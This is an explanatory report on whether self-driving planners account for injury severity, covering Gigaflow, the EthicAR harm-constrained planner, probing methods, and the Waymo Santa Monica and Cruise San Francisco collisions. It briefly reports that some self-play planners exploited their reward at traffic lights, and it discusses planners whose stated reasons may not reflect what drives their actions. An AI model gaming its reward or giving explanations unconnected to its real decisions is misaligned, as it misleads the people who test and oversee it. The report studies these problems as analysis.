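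Gigaflow treats a pedestrian as another road user with a small outline and the same reward formula. If a car at 54 km/h hits a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h and both have $\alpha=3$, the car loses 4.5 points and the pedestrian, who would probably go to hospital, loses only about 3.1. The simulator detects when two outlines touch but doesn't simulate the crash itself, so it can't account for what the impact would do to either party.

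The network's inputs are just as limited. It receives each nearby road user's position, direction, velocity, length and width, and static obstacles appear as vehicles that don't move. If a cardboard box and a motionless child had outlines of the same size in the same place, the network would receive identical inputs, so this research planner, which works from a list of objects, would respond to both in the same way. A network that received camera images could distinguish the two, but this reward would not teach it to treat the child as more important.

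Training by reward tends to produce only the behavior that is rewarded. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners in a similar way on the map of a real city. The planners fell short of Gigaflow's results, partly because they had no incentive to stop at stop signs and found ways to exploit the reward at traffic lights. A missing incentive to hit people more gently would be harder to notice, because it would show only in the few runs that end in a collision.

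The learned caution also depends on the other road users in the simulator. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, which covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, with a complex one that also covers factors such as comfort and lane position. With either reward, planners rarely collided among copies of themselves but did much worse among vehicles that followed a standard driving formula. A better collision penalty would not by itself solve this, because a planner that has practised only with road users who get out of its way may misjudge a person who doesn't.

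Researchers can combine reward with imitation to keep a planner closer to human habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and it adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would. The added reward could restore some of the caution that human drivers show near pedestrians, again without assigning a numerical value to injury.

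### From training to the road

Self-play has also moved into commercial development. PlusAI, which develops automated trucks, says its SuperDrive software practices difficult encounters with other drivers through self-play. According to PlusAI (2026), the learned part proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints before the truck follows one. The company's description is consistent with a planner trained on either a graded or a flat injury penalty, since a collision check can reject a path without estimating the harm a collision would cause.

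Companies can also grade crash severity without building the grading into the car's software. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* describes testing software that sorts simulated crashes into four severity classes, from S0 to S3, for both parties. It bases the class on the change in velocity for a crash between two vehicles, and on the vehicle's speed for a crash with a vulnerable road user. A developer could use these classes to select training situations or to set a reward, and the car would then learn from a measure of severity that its own software does not calculate.

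### A harm equation in the training signal

Li and Okhrin (2025), two researchers at TU Dresden, built a planner that works this way but uses a measure of harm instead of severity classes. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, they used the Munich harm equation to train a network called EthicAR. They later renamed the study *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*.

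EthicAR chooses a sideways position, a target speed and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional software turns these choices into a smooth path and follows it. During training, EthicAR evaluates each choice in two ways.

The planner gains points for keeping to the desired speed and making progress, loses points for jerky motion, and gets 25 points for arriving. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. These penalties are fixed, so they don't depend on the speed of the impact. The difference between the penalties for hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian is also small. A collision ends the run, so the planner also loses any points it could still have earned, whoever it hit.

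The harm equation enters through a separate cost:

1. A prediction network estimates where nearby vehicles will go. For pedestrians and cyclists, the program takes their actual recorded movements and adds random noise.
2. For each moment of the planned path, the program checks whether the car's outline would overlap the other road user's outline at the expected position. If not, the collision probability is zero.
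3. If they overlap, the program sets the probability to $e^{-D^2/2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the car and the expected position, measured relative to the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. From this probability and the harm value, it calculates a risk in the same way as the Munich planner, once for the car and once for the other road user.
5. It combines the Munich planner's Bayes, equality and maximin terms, with equal weights, into one cost. Li and Okhrin left out the discount for people judged responsible.

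Training then looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that earns the most reward $J(\pi)$ while the expected total cost $D(\pi)$ stays within a limit $\eta$. The program does this by working with

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta).$$

While the cost is above the limit, the program raises $\lambda$, which gives the cost more weight. When the cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, so the planner gains little from making anyone even safer.

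EthicAR's limit applies to the expected total cost over many drives, whereas the Munich limit applies to each person on each path. EthicAR could therefore expose one cyclist to a high risk and stay within its limit, as long as it drove carefully enough the rest of the time. Step 2 also assigns no risk to a path that passes a pedestrian with a hand's width to spare, because the path does not overlap the pedestrian's expected position. A small movement by the pedestrian would still cause a collision.

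Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, and the cost was close to zero for most of the training. Li and Okhrin therefore had the program more often revisit the moments where the network's forecast of its reward or cost had been most wrong. Of the versions they compared, only the one with both this feature and a memory of recent traffic kept its cost within the limit during training.

### What the harm equation contributes

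The study lists the coefficients of its harm equation, so they can replace the invented ones used earlier for the Munich planner. The table below shows how the training and test signals treat an 1,800 kg car that hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian. The harm value is for a frontal impact, without the adjustment for side and rear impacts.

| Car's speed | Benchmark collision score | Gigaflow penalty ($\alpha=3$) | EthicAR crash penalty | EthicAR harm value |
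|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 0 | 3.5 | 15 | 0.026 |
| 36 km/h | 0 | 4.0 | 15 | 0.060 |
| 54 km/h | 0 | 4.5 | 15 | 0.129 |

Only the harm value rises steeply with speed, and it also depends on who is hurt. In the collision at 36 km/h, it is 0.012 for the people in the car and five times that for the pedestrian. Even so, the values for pedestrians are probably too low, because Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients and omit the Munich team's higher curve for vulnerable road users.

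The researchers trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic situations that Waymo had recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 others. A standard version learned from the reward alone. A selfish version was also trained to limit the risk to the automated car, and an ethical version to limit the risk to everyone. The results below are for the strictest of the three limits they tried, 0.6.

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
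|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version cut the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard version. The selfish version cut it by 75 per cent without counting other people at all, since a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting them. Counting others lowered the risk further, from 0.099 to 0.071, but that difference is small compared with the spread of about 0.07 in both figures.

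Li and Okhrin also report that the ethical version was safer for the car itself than the selfish one, but this holds for only two of the three cost limits. At the loosest limit, the ethical car had a higher risk (0.031) than the selfish car (0.025).

The risks also cannot be read as chances of injury. In one test, the standard car turned left close to another turning vehicle, and the recorded risk to others reached 0.7, although there was no collision. With the listed coefficients, a single road user's risk could be that high only if a collision was nearly certain and would change their velocity by more than 100 km/h. The figures may be totals for several road users. They are useful for comparing the versions, but, as in the Munich simulations, the planners were graded with the harm equation they had already used.

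The individual situations are easier to interpret. On a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, the standard car tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another situation, a vehicle turned right into the car's path. The standard car had priority and hit it, while EthicAR, which had already moved over to give a cyclist room, let the vehicle in. EthicAR drove sensibly in both situations, but minimizing collision probability alone would lead to the same behavior. As with the Munich planner, nobody tested a version with the same collision probabilities and a constant harm value, so the effect of including harm has not been measured.

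According to the summary of the renamed study, the planner had 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts than comparable planners that completed their drives equally often. A count of conflicts doesn't measure how badly anyone would have been hurt.

### Whether EthicAR calculates harm on the road

After training, EthicAR probably no longer calculates a harm value when choosing the car's actions. Li and Okhrin don't say so directly, but the inputs they list are only the car's own motion, the road, the next points on the route, and the relative positions and speeds of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. The network turns these straight into a target position and speed. In the tests, a separate calculation produced the risk figures for the researchers to study.

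The harm equation shaped how EthicAR learned to drive. If an engineer found that the Munich planner underestimated injuries to cyclists, they could correct its injury curve, and the planner would use the new values in its next planning cycle. To make the same correction in EthicAR, engineers would have to retrain it.

The network's inputs also limit how closely those habits can reflect potential harm. The equation uses the mass of both parties, but the network doesn't receive the mass of a nearby vehicle, so it can't distinguish a small car from a loaded truck moving the same way. Pedestrians and cyclists share four slots in the input, and there is no slot for a cardboard box.

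The first three of the four questions have clear answers for the training program, because it calculated a quantity that varied with the other person's injury, and that quantity changed how the planner learned to drive. The answers for the finished network depend on whether something inside it still varies with harm.

### Reasons in words

Some learned planners produce a sentence along with the path, such as "slowing down for a child near the road". The sentence isn't necessarily evidence of what the software weighs, because the network may have learned the sentence and the braking separately, from recordings in which someone had added an explanation to each manoeuvre. It would then produce a plausible reason alongside the right action even if the two had no connection inside the network.

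Researchers can test how a planner's stated reason relates to its driving by changing either the reason or the camera images. If the planner writes its reason before it chooses a path, they can replace "child" with "cardboard box" in the sentence, leave the images alone and see whether the car still brakes. If the path stays the same, the sentence didn't cause the braking. They can also edit the child out of the images. If the car no longer brakes but the sentence still mentions a child, the reason doesn't describe what the planner responded to.

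A sentence that passes both tests may still have nothing to do with injury. "A child near the road" only describes an object and its location, and a planner could brake in response to those words because children move unpredictably or because drivers in the recordings braked for them. "A collision could seriously injure the child" does mention injury, but the planner might write it at both 5 km/h and 50 km/h. Researchers would need to vary the speed of the possible impact while keeping its probability the same, and check that both the wording and the driving changed with the speed.

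### Looking for injury inside the network

A network that doesn't produce language can still contain a quantity that tracks injury, even if no designer labelled it. The simplest way to look for one is to change the inputs and record how the driving changes. Gigaflow's network receives the weights in its reward as inputs, so that one network can drive in many styles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random combinations of these weights through nuPlan situations and ranked the settings by how well they explained the differences between the resulting paths. The top six settings concerned position and direction in the lane, comfort, and how close the car had to come to its goal, and did not include the weight on collisions.

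The network may still take collisions into account. A crash may be such a bad outcome under nearly every setting that changing the weight makes little difference in ordinary traffic. The experiment also couldn't test the part of the penalty that grows with speed, because the factor for that part stayed fixed at 0.1.

A more direct method examines the network's internal activity, the list of numbers $h$ that one of its layers produces for a given traffic situation. EthicAR would be a good subject, because its code is public and the harm equation that trained it is known:

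1. Run the planner through thousands of situations and record $h$ each time.
2. Calculate the harm value for the nearest pedestrian in each situation.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate high-harm from low-harm situations using a weighted sum $w\cdot h+b$.
4. Test the probe on situations that it hasn't been trained on.
5. If it succeeds, run the planner again, replace $h$ with $h+\varepsilon w$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and see whether the car slows down or moves away.

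In step 4, a probe could easily appear to find harm when it had only found speed, because harm rises with speed and the car's speed is one of the inputs. Researchers would have to compare situations with the same speed and collision probability but different harm. For example, they could put a car and a pedestrian in the same position with the same motion, since a collision would injure the pedestrian much more severely than someone in the car.

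The last step tests whether the network uses the information the probe found. If shifting the activity along $w$ makes the car brake harder, the network probably uses that information to choose its action. The researchers should also try shifts of the same size in random directions, because any large disturbance can make a network drive strangely.

Even a clean result might mean that the probe had detected a fixed ranking of pedestrians above vehicles instead of harm, because EthicAR's network also learned from a crash penalty of 15 points for pedestrians and 10 for vehicles. Training a second copy of EthicAR with the same crash penalties and a constant harm value would settle this. If the same shift had the same effect in both copies, the harm equation wasn't the cause.

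## The Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked hard before it hit her, and Waymo said afterwards that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. Researchers can look for a harm value in EthicAR's public code, but Waymo doesn't publish its software, so outsiders have to rely on the company's statements, its reports to regulators and how its cars behave.

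### The collision and the investigations

The car, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h), according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, passing between it and the large Chevrolet SUV ahead. She was crossing from the Waymo's left and had almost cleared it when it hit her near its right headlight.

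Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that it slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the speed as 6 mph. A car braking hard from 6 mph stops in less than half a metre, so the Waymo came close to stopping in time. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb. Police did not report any injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor ones, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

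NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB, working from video, describes a queue of traffic. The difference affects how much warning the Waymo had, because a double-parked car near a school may well have stopped to let a child out, while a queue at a stop sign is ordinary traffic.

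NHTSA is mainly investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

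Neither agency appears to have announced a finding since. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November carried in Claims Journal, mentions the January investigation but no outcome. It covers a separate NHTSA inquiry into whether a software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

NHTSA also asked Waymo to explain the decision-making that led to the collision and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. The answers could show whether the software treats a child differently from other pedestrians. But the public copy of Waymo's reply contains only the questions, apparently because the answers are confidential.

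### Where the figure of 14 mph comes from

Waymo claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, citing a "peer-reviewed model". The company doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly NIEON, which models a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo announced a successor to NIEON in June 2026, and the news report *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) attributes the January claim to the company's "previous computer model".

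Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how they used NIEON at Waymo to simulate a human driver's response:

1. The simulation puts the model driver in the place of Waymo's car, with the same position and speed as the danger begins.
2. A statistical model, fitted to records of human driving, predicts how long an attentive person would take to respond. The time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up.
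3. The driver brakes. The deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², values taken from human crashes and near-crashes. The simulation also tries swerving to either side while braking.
4. If the car still hits something, the software calculates how severe the collision was.

This standard is demanding in one respect, because the model driver never looks away. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists. They tested the model on 16 dangerous situations from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the model driver prevented 10.

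Waymo (2022) describes the papers behind this method as peer-reviewed. That review can't have covered the calculation for Santa Monica, which Waymo published five days after the collision. The company did not say how long the model driver took to respond or how far away the girl was when she came into view.

A rough check of the claim is still possible. With the model's braking, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 2.1 metres, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 4.1 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the two-metre difference in a quarter of a second. If Waymo's car braked about as hard as the model driver, the company's claim implies that its car began braking a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have. That is plausible for a computer that continuously monitors every direction.

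### What a slower approach would have changed

The comparison depends heavily on its first step, which gives the model driver the car's approach speed. Scanlon and colleagues do this deliberately. They distinguish collision avoidance (urgent braking or swerving) from conflict avoidance (staying out of danger earlier, such as by obeying the speed limit or allowing for blocked views). NIEON measures only the urgent response. Waymo's 14 mph estimate is therefore for a driver already passing the queue at 17 mph, and doesn't show whether a careful driver would have gone that fast.

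The table below shows how much the approach speed matters. It assumes that the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to respond (an invented figure), that the girl comes into view at the same distance each time, and that Waymo's car brakes as hard as the model driver. Under these assumptions, Waymo's car would have to respond in about 0.5 seconds to match the reported speeds.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car hits at | Model driver hits at |
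|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 24 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

If the model driver takes one second to respond instead, the impact speeds change by only about 1 mph. The table also leaves out the girl's movement, which would favour the slower cars because she would have had more time to get across.

The result for Waymo's car at 15 mph doesn't depend on the invented response time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² is 253, or about 15.9². If the reported speeds are accurate, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car approaching at any speed below about 16 mph, so driving a little over 1 mph slower would probably have prevented the collision.

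This doesn't make Waymo's comparison wrong, but the comparison leaves out two kinds of driver. A person driving at the street's 25 mph speed limit would have hit the girl before starting to brake. Waymo's car was much safer than that driver, mostly because it was going more slowly. But a parent who knew the street and crept past the queue at 12 mph would not have hit her.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that people should judge an automated car by whether it could reasonably have avoided a crash. He lists not driving more conservatively near playgrounds and school zones as one failure. He also imagines a fleet that drives like 18-year-olds, who may miss subtle signs of danger and rely entirely on quick reactions. His points are about automated cars in general, but they apply to a comparison that credits Waymo's car for its reactions and ignores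 how it drove as it approached.

Waymo (2026) announced a model that could fill this gap, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with TU Delft. Unlike many older models, ReD can simulate how a competent driver anticipates and avoids danger before any emergency. It could estimate how fast such a driver would have passed the queue on 24th Street, but the announcement includes no result for the Santa Monica collision.

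### From impact speed to injury

Waymo also claims that its car's braking made the collision less severe, but gives no probability of injury at either speed. Researchers usually estimate that probability with an injury-risk curve:

1. They collect records of collisions in which investigators have estimated the impact speed and doctors have diagnosed the injuries.
2. They sort the victims into those with a serious injury (MAIS3+) and those without.
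3. They fit a curve, often S-shaped, that shows how the share of serious injuries rises with speed.
4. For a new collision, they read the probability off the curve at the impact speed.

The Munich harm equation is a curve of this kind, although it uses the change in a person's velocity instead of the impact speed. For a 30 kg child hit by a car of about two tonnes, the equation with Li and Okhrin's coefficients gives a probability of serious injury of about 1.8 per cent at 6 mph and 3.3 per cent at 14 mph.

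These figures are poor estimates of the girl's risk. The coefficients probably describe people inside vehicles, who are better protected. The curve also gives 1.1 per cent for a collision at zero speed, so more than half of the estimate for 6 mph does not come from the impact. The car's kinetic energy, by comparison, would have been more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

Any injury-risk curve is hard to estimate at low speeds because serious injuries are rare there. If 2 out of 100 pedestrians in a hypothetical sample were seriously injured when hit at about 6 mph, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Crash records may also miss many gentle collisions because nobody needed treatment, and a curve fitted to the remaining cases would overstate the risk.

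The uncertainty is greater for children. The front of an SUV may hit a nine-year-old in the chest or head but an adult in the hip or thigh, so an injury risk curve based mostly on adults could be wrong for her. Researchers could fit a separate curve for children, but they would have fewer cases. If they had records of 20 children hit at low speed and none was seriously injured, the true risk of serious injury could still be as high as 14 per cent.

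The girl's minor injuries are consistent with Waymo's claim, but they are very weak evidence that the lower speed spared her a serious injury. Even if the risk of serious injury at 14 mph were 10 per cent, nine out of ten children hit at that speed would escape it. The general finding that slower impacts injure people less is better evidence.

### Calculating injury outside the car

Waymo's safety researchers do calculate injury risk. In the Chandler study, Scanlon and colleagues estimated the probability of a serious injury for the people in each simulated collision, took the highest value and added up the results:

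$$n_{\text{MAIS3+}}=\sum_{i}\max p_i(\text{MAIS3+}).$$

Three collisions with highest values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 would add up to 0.45 expected collisions with a serious injury. For pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers used injury models that Nie and colleagues published in 2013. By this measure, Waymo's software removed 93 per cent of the serious-injury risk in the 16 situations, and the model driver removed 84 per cent. The calculation covers only the first impact, so it would leave out any injury a car caused by driving on afterwards.

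Waymo (2022) says it also tests new software releases by comparing them with the model driver on how well they avoid crashes and reduce the risk of serious injury. For real collisions, the company uses sensor data and a model of momentum to estimate how abruptly a vehicle's velocity changed, but its published graph of these estimates leaves out pedestrians.

Waymo's test software therefore calculates a number that varies with the severity of an injury, including one to a person outside the car, and researchers can check it against crash records. That number may influence how the cars drive, because engineers could reject a release that scores badly or adjust it until it scores better. But the car doesn't need to calculate it to choose a path or brake for a child. The test software can calculate it after the simulation has determined who was hit and how fast.

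The car might still calculate injury risk. An injury-risk curve takes very little computing power, and the Munich planner evaluates one for very many possible collisions in every cycle. The "damage score" in Waymo's 2024 recall report might come from such a curve, but no public document shows this.

The car's braking doesn't show whether Waymo's software weighs injuries either. In Tempe, Uber's software was designed to slow the car only gently once it could no longer avoid a collision, while Waymo's car braked hard and still hit the girl. The hard braking could have been meant to soften the impact, but a planner that only minimised the probability of a collision would have done the same. The car was within half a metre of stopping and the girl had almost cleared its path, so braking hard offered the best chance of missing her.

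### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

Even a car with very fast reactions can't stop in time for someone who steps out right in front of it. It can only reduce the danger by slowing down before its sensors detect anyone. To do this deliberately, the software needs some way to represent a person who might be there but hasn't been detected.

One method uses distance. The software knows where the other vehicles are and can calculate which parts of the road they hide. It then assumes that a pedestrian could emerge from any hidden area, and limits the car's speed so that it could stop in time. If a pedestrian would come into view at a distance $d$, the speed $v$ has to satisfy

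$$v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d,$$

where $\rho$ is the car's response time and $a$ is its braking. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the car may drive at up to 15 mph if the pedestrian would appear 6 metres ahead, but only 11 mph if the distance is 4 metres.

Applying this method strictly would nearly stop traffic, because a child could step out from behind any parked van with less than a metre to spare. Designers therefore have to decide which possibilities the car may ignore, just as someone has to choose the parameters of Mobileye's rules. They give the software only the resulting distance or assumed walking speed.

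In a second method, the planner assigns each hidden area a small probability that someone will emerge from it, perhaps a higher one near a school at drop-off time, and includes this in its cost function. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000, and the car would hit the person if it were travelling at 17 mph but could stop in time if it were travelling at 12 mph. Slowing down then cuts the probability of a collision from 1 in 1,000 to zero. If the penalty for a collision is large enough to outweigh the lost time, the car slows down, even if the penalty is the same for a child and a cardboard box.

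A learned planner may not represent hidden people separately. If the human drivers in its training data slow down beside queues near schools, it can learn to do the same from how the street looks.

These methods all work without a harm value, but adding one would change some decisions. Suppose the only danger is that a child steps out 2 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second, the car hits her before it starts to brake, whether it is travelling at 17 mph or 12. The collision probability is the same at both speeds, so slowing down wouldn't reduce the expected penalty if the planner used a flat penalty, but it probably would if the planner used a harm value, because the slower impact would probably injure her less. To show that a car weighs injury to hidden pedestrians, someone would have to find that it slows down even where this can't prevent a collision.

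### What is documented about Waymo's approach speed

The public record gives the speed of Waymo's car in Santa Monica but not the reason for it. According to the NTSB, the car hit the girl in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the distances don't establish it. If the car left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph, it could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently over the roughly 8 metres before it began to brake.

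The car was also travelling 8 mph below the limit when the girl appeared. Waymo's software may have kept its speed down because of the school or the queue. But the four vehicles ahead of the girl's would have taken up perhaps 25 to 30 metres, so the car had only just turned the corner and may still have been speeding up. Its low speed is therefore ambiguous, like the slowing of Uber's car before its planned turn in Tempe.

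Scanlon and colleagues treat allowing for blocked views as part of avoiding conflicts, and they describe an automated car slowing because another vehicle is edging into a junction. That vehicle is visible, so the example doesn't show how Waymo's software treats a child hidden from view. Waymo's account of the collision begins with the car detecting the girl and doesn't mention any slowing before that.

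NHTSA also asked Waymo how it identifies and maps school zones and determines their speed limits. If the car takes a lower limit from its map, it will drive more slowly near a school without calculating anything about injury.

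## The Cruise car that dragged an injured pedestrian

A car can keep injuring someone after hitting them. On 2 October 2023, at about 9.29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over her. The Cruise car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then pulled away, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

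Most of the public evidence comes from a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. Cruise (2024) released it with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Large parts of the published analysis are blacked out, and Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The times and speeds are probably reliable because they come from the car's recordings, but Exponent's judgements about what the car could have avoided deserve more caution.

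### From the crosswalk to the final stop

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through the two reports. Times in the table start when the Cruise car touched the woman.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for a red light | The software starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction |
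| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | Oncoming traffic stops her in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Braking | The left front wheel runs over her |
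| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Rising, later up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Moving | A wheel-speed fault triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

### Losing track of her

The software tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. It began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her, as she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. It then classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car still braked, without needing to recognise her as a person, because its software detected that something occupied the road ahead.

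Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided touching the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It started braking about half a second later than that. Exponent didn't calculate how much a slightly earlier response would have reduced the force of the impact.

Exponent also suggests in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's own figure for the last moment at which braking would have prevented the collision, which was more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. The claim is more plausible for a human driver, because Exponent assumes that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another second or so to stop.

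The software didn't react to the Nissan because it compared other people's predicted paths only with the Cruise car's own. Almost five seconds before contact, its predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. Neither path crossed the Cruise car's, so the car kept accelerating. Many planners that weigh collisions also consider only those involving their own car. The Munich planner, for example, calculates harm only for collisions with the automated car. Such planners don't account for an injury that someone else is about to cause, even if the injured person may end up in front of the automated car.

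Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect software to follow a person through such an impact, and one called the situation an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that the car behaved as if the pedestrian were no longer there, even though another vehicle had just hit her a few feet away. Even without following her every movement, the software could have treated her disappearance as a reason to slow down.

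### Why the software recorded a side impact

After contact, a separate part of the software, the collision detection system, had to decide what had happened. It worked in stages:

1. It combined data from several sources and checked whether they exceeded a threshold. They did, so it recorded a collision.
2. To find where the car had been hit, it looked up the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact.
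3. It used the location, the type of object and other factors to estimate how severe the collision was.
4. The estimate determined whether the car would make an emergency stop or pull over out of traffic.

The mistake happened at the second stage. The woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors that supplied the positions. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. That led to a less severe rating and the command to pull over.

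The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software didn't classify the spot as a place to stop, and the car drove on. Exponent counts the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed where it was even though its software had the woman's location wrong, and nobody watching could have detected that error.

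The car pulled over because its software had the wrong position for the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that the flickering label played no part in that decision, because after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user.

### A severity level ranked by injury

Exponent writes that in the third stage, Cruise's software ranked collisions in levels "according to injury likelihood". The lowest level meant the greatest risk, the reverse of the MAIS grades that doctors use. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) confirms that the car's response depended partly on "perceived severity".

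So a robotaxi carrying passengers on public roads used a quantity that was meant to vary with injury, and it changed what the car did. The special category for vulnerable road users suggests that the levels covered injuries to people outside the car, but they may have covered passengers' injuries too. Researchers could compare the levels with hospital records, but the tables that define the levels are blacked out, and Cruise doesn't appear to have published any such comparison.

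If the car had hit either the cardboard box or the child from the earlier example, the software would have put both in the same category. This can be a sensible way to account for injury after a collision when it is unclear what the car hit, because treating a trapped child as a box is much worse than the reverse.

The ranking is limited evidence about Cruise's driving in general, because it applied only once the car had detected a collision, and the published analysis doesn't show how the planner scored possible collisions beforehand. The ranking also gave the wrong answer on the night of the crash, because the severity estimate relied on the wrong position for the victim.

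### No lasting sign that someone might be hurt

The software did not correct its wrong first estimate, despite plenty of later evidence. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. About two seconds into the pullover, the left front wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's movement.

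The car finally stopped because its software registered a mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and entered what Cruise called a degraded state. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this mode slows the car gradually, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Without the fault, it might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

Cruise defined a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures", meaning failures that stay on record after the signal that revealed them has gone. The software could therefore record that a component might be broken and restrict the car's movement because of it. As far as the published analysis shows, it had nothing similar for a person who might be injured under or beside the car. The severity level could represent likely injury at the moment of impact, but it didn't keep the car stopped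 when the person's location was unknown.

Such a record could be simple. The software could set it whenever the car touches something that may be a person, or when a tracked person vanishes close to the car, and keep the car still until the record is cleared. Seeing the person walk away, or having a remote worker check the cameras, might be enough to clear it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote worker's approval before it moved again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood", but by then the car was already pulling over.

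### Whether staying still represents an injury

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. It stated in the recall filing that an update to the collision detection system would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but did not explain how. Cruise could have done this by improving the estimate, so that the software would place the woman in front of the car and rate the collision as more severe, or by adding a simpler rule that keeps the car still after a wider range of impacts.

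A rule of staying still can work even if the software doesn't represent injuries. If a car stops after every contact and waits for a human to release it, the software only has to detect the contact. It would respond the same way to a shopping trolley and a trapped pedestrian, and the pedestrian would be as safe as if the software had estimated the harm perfectly.

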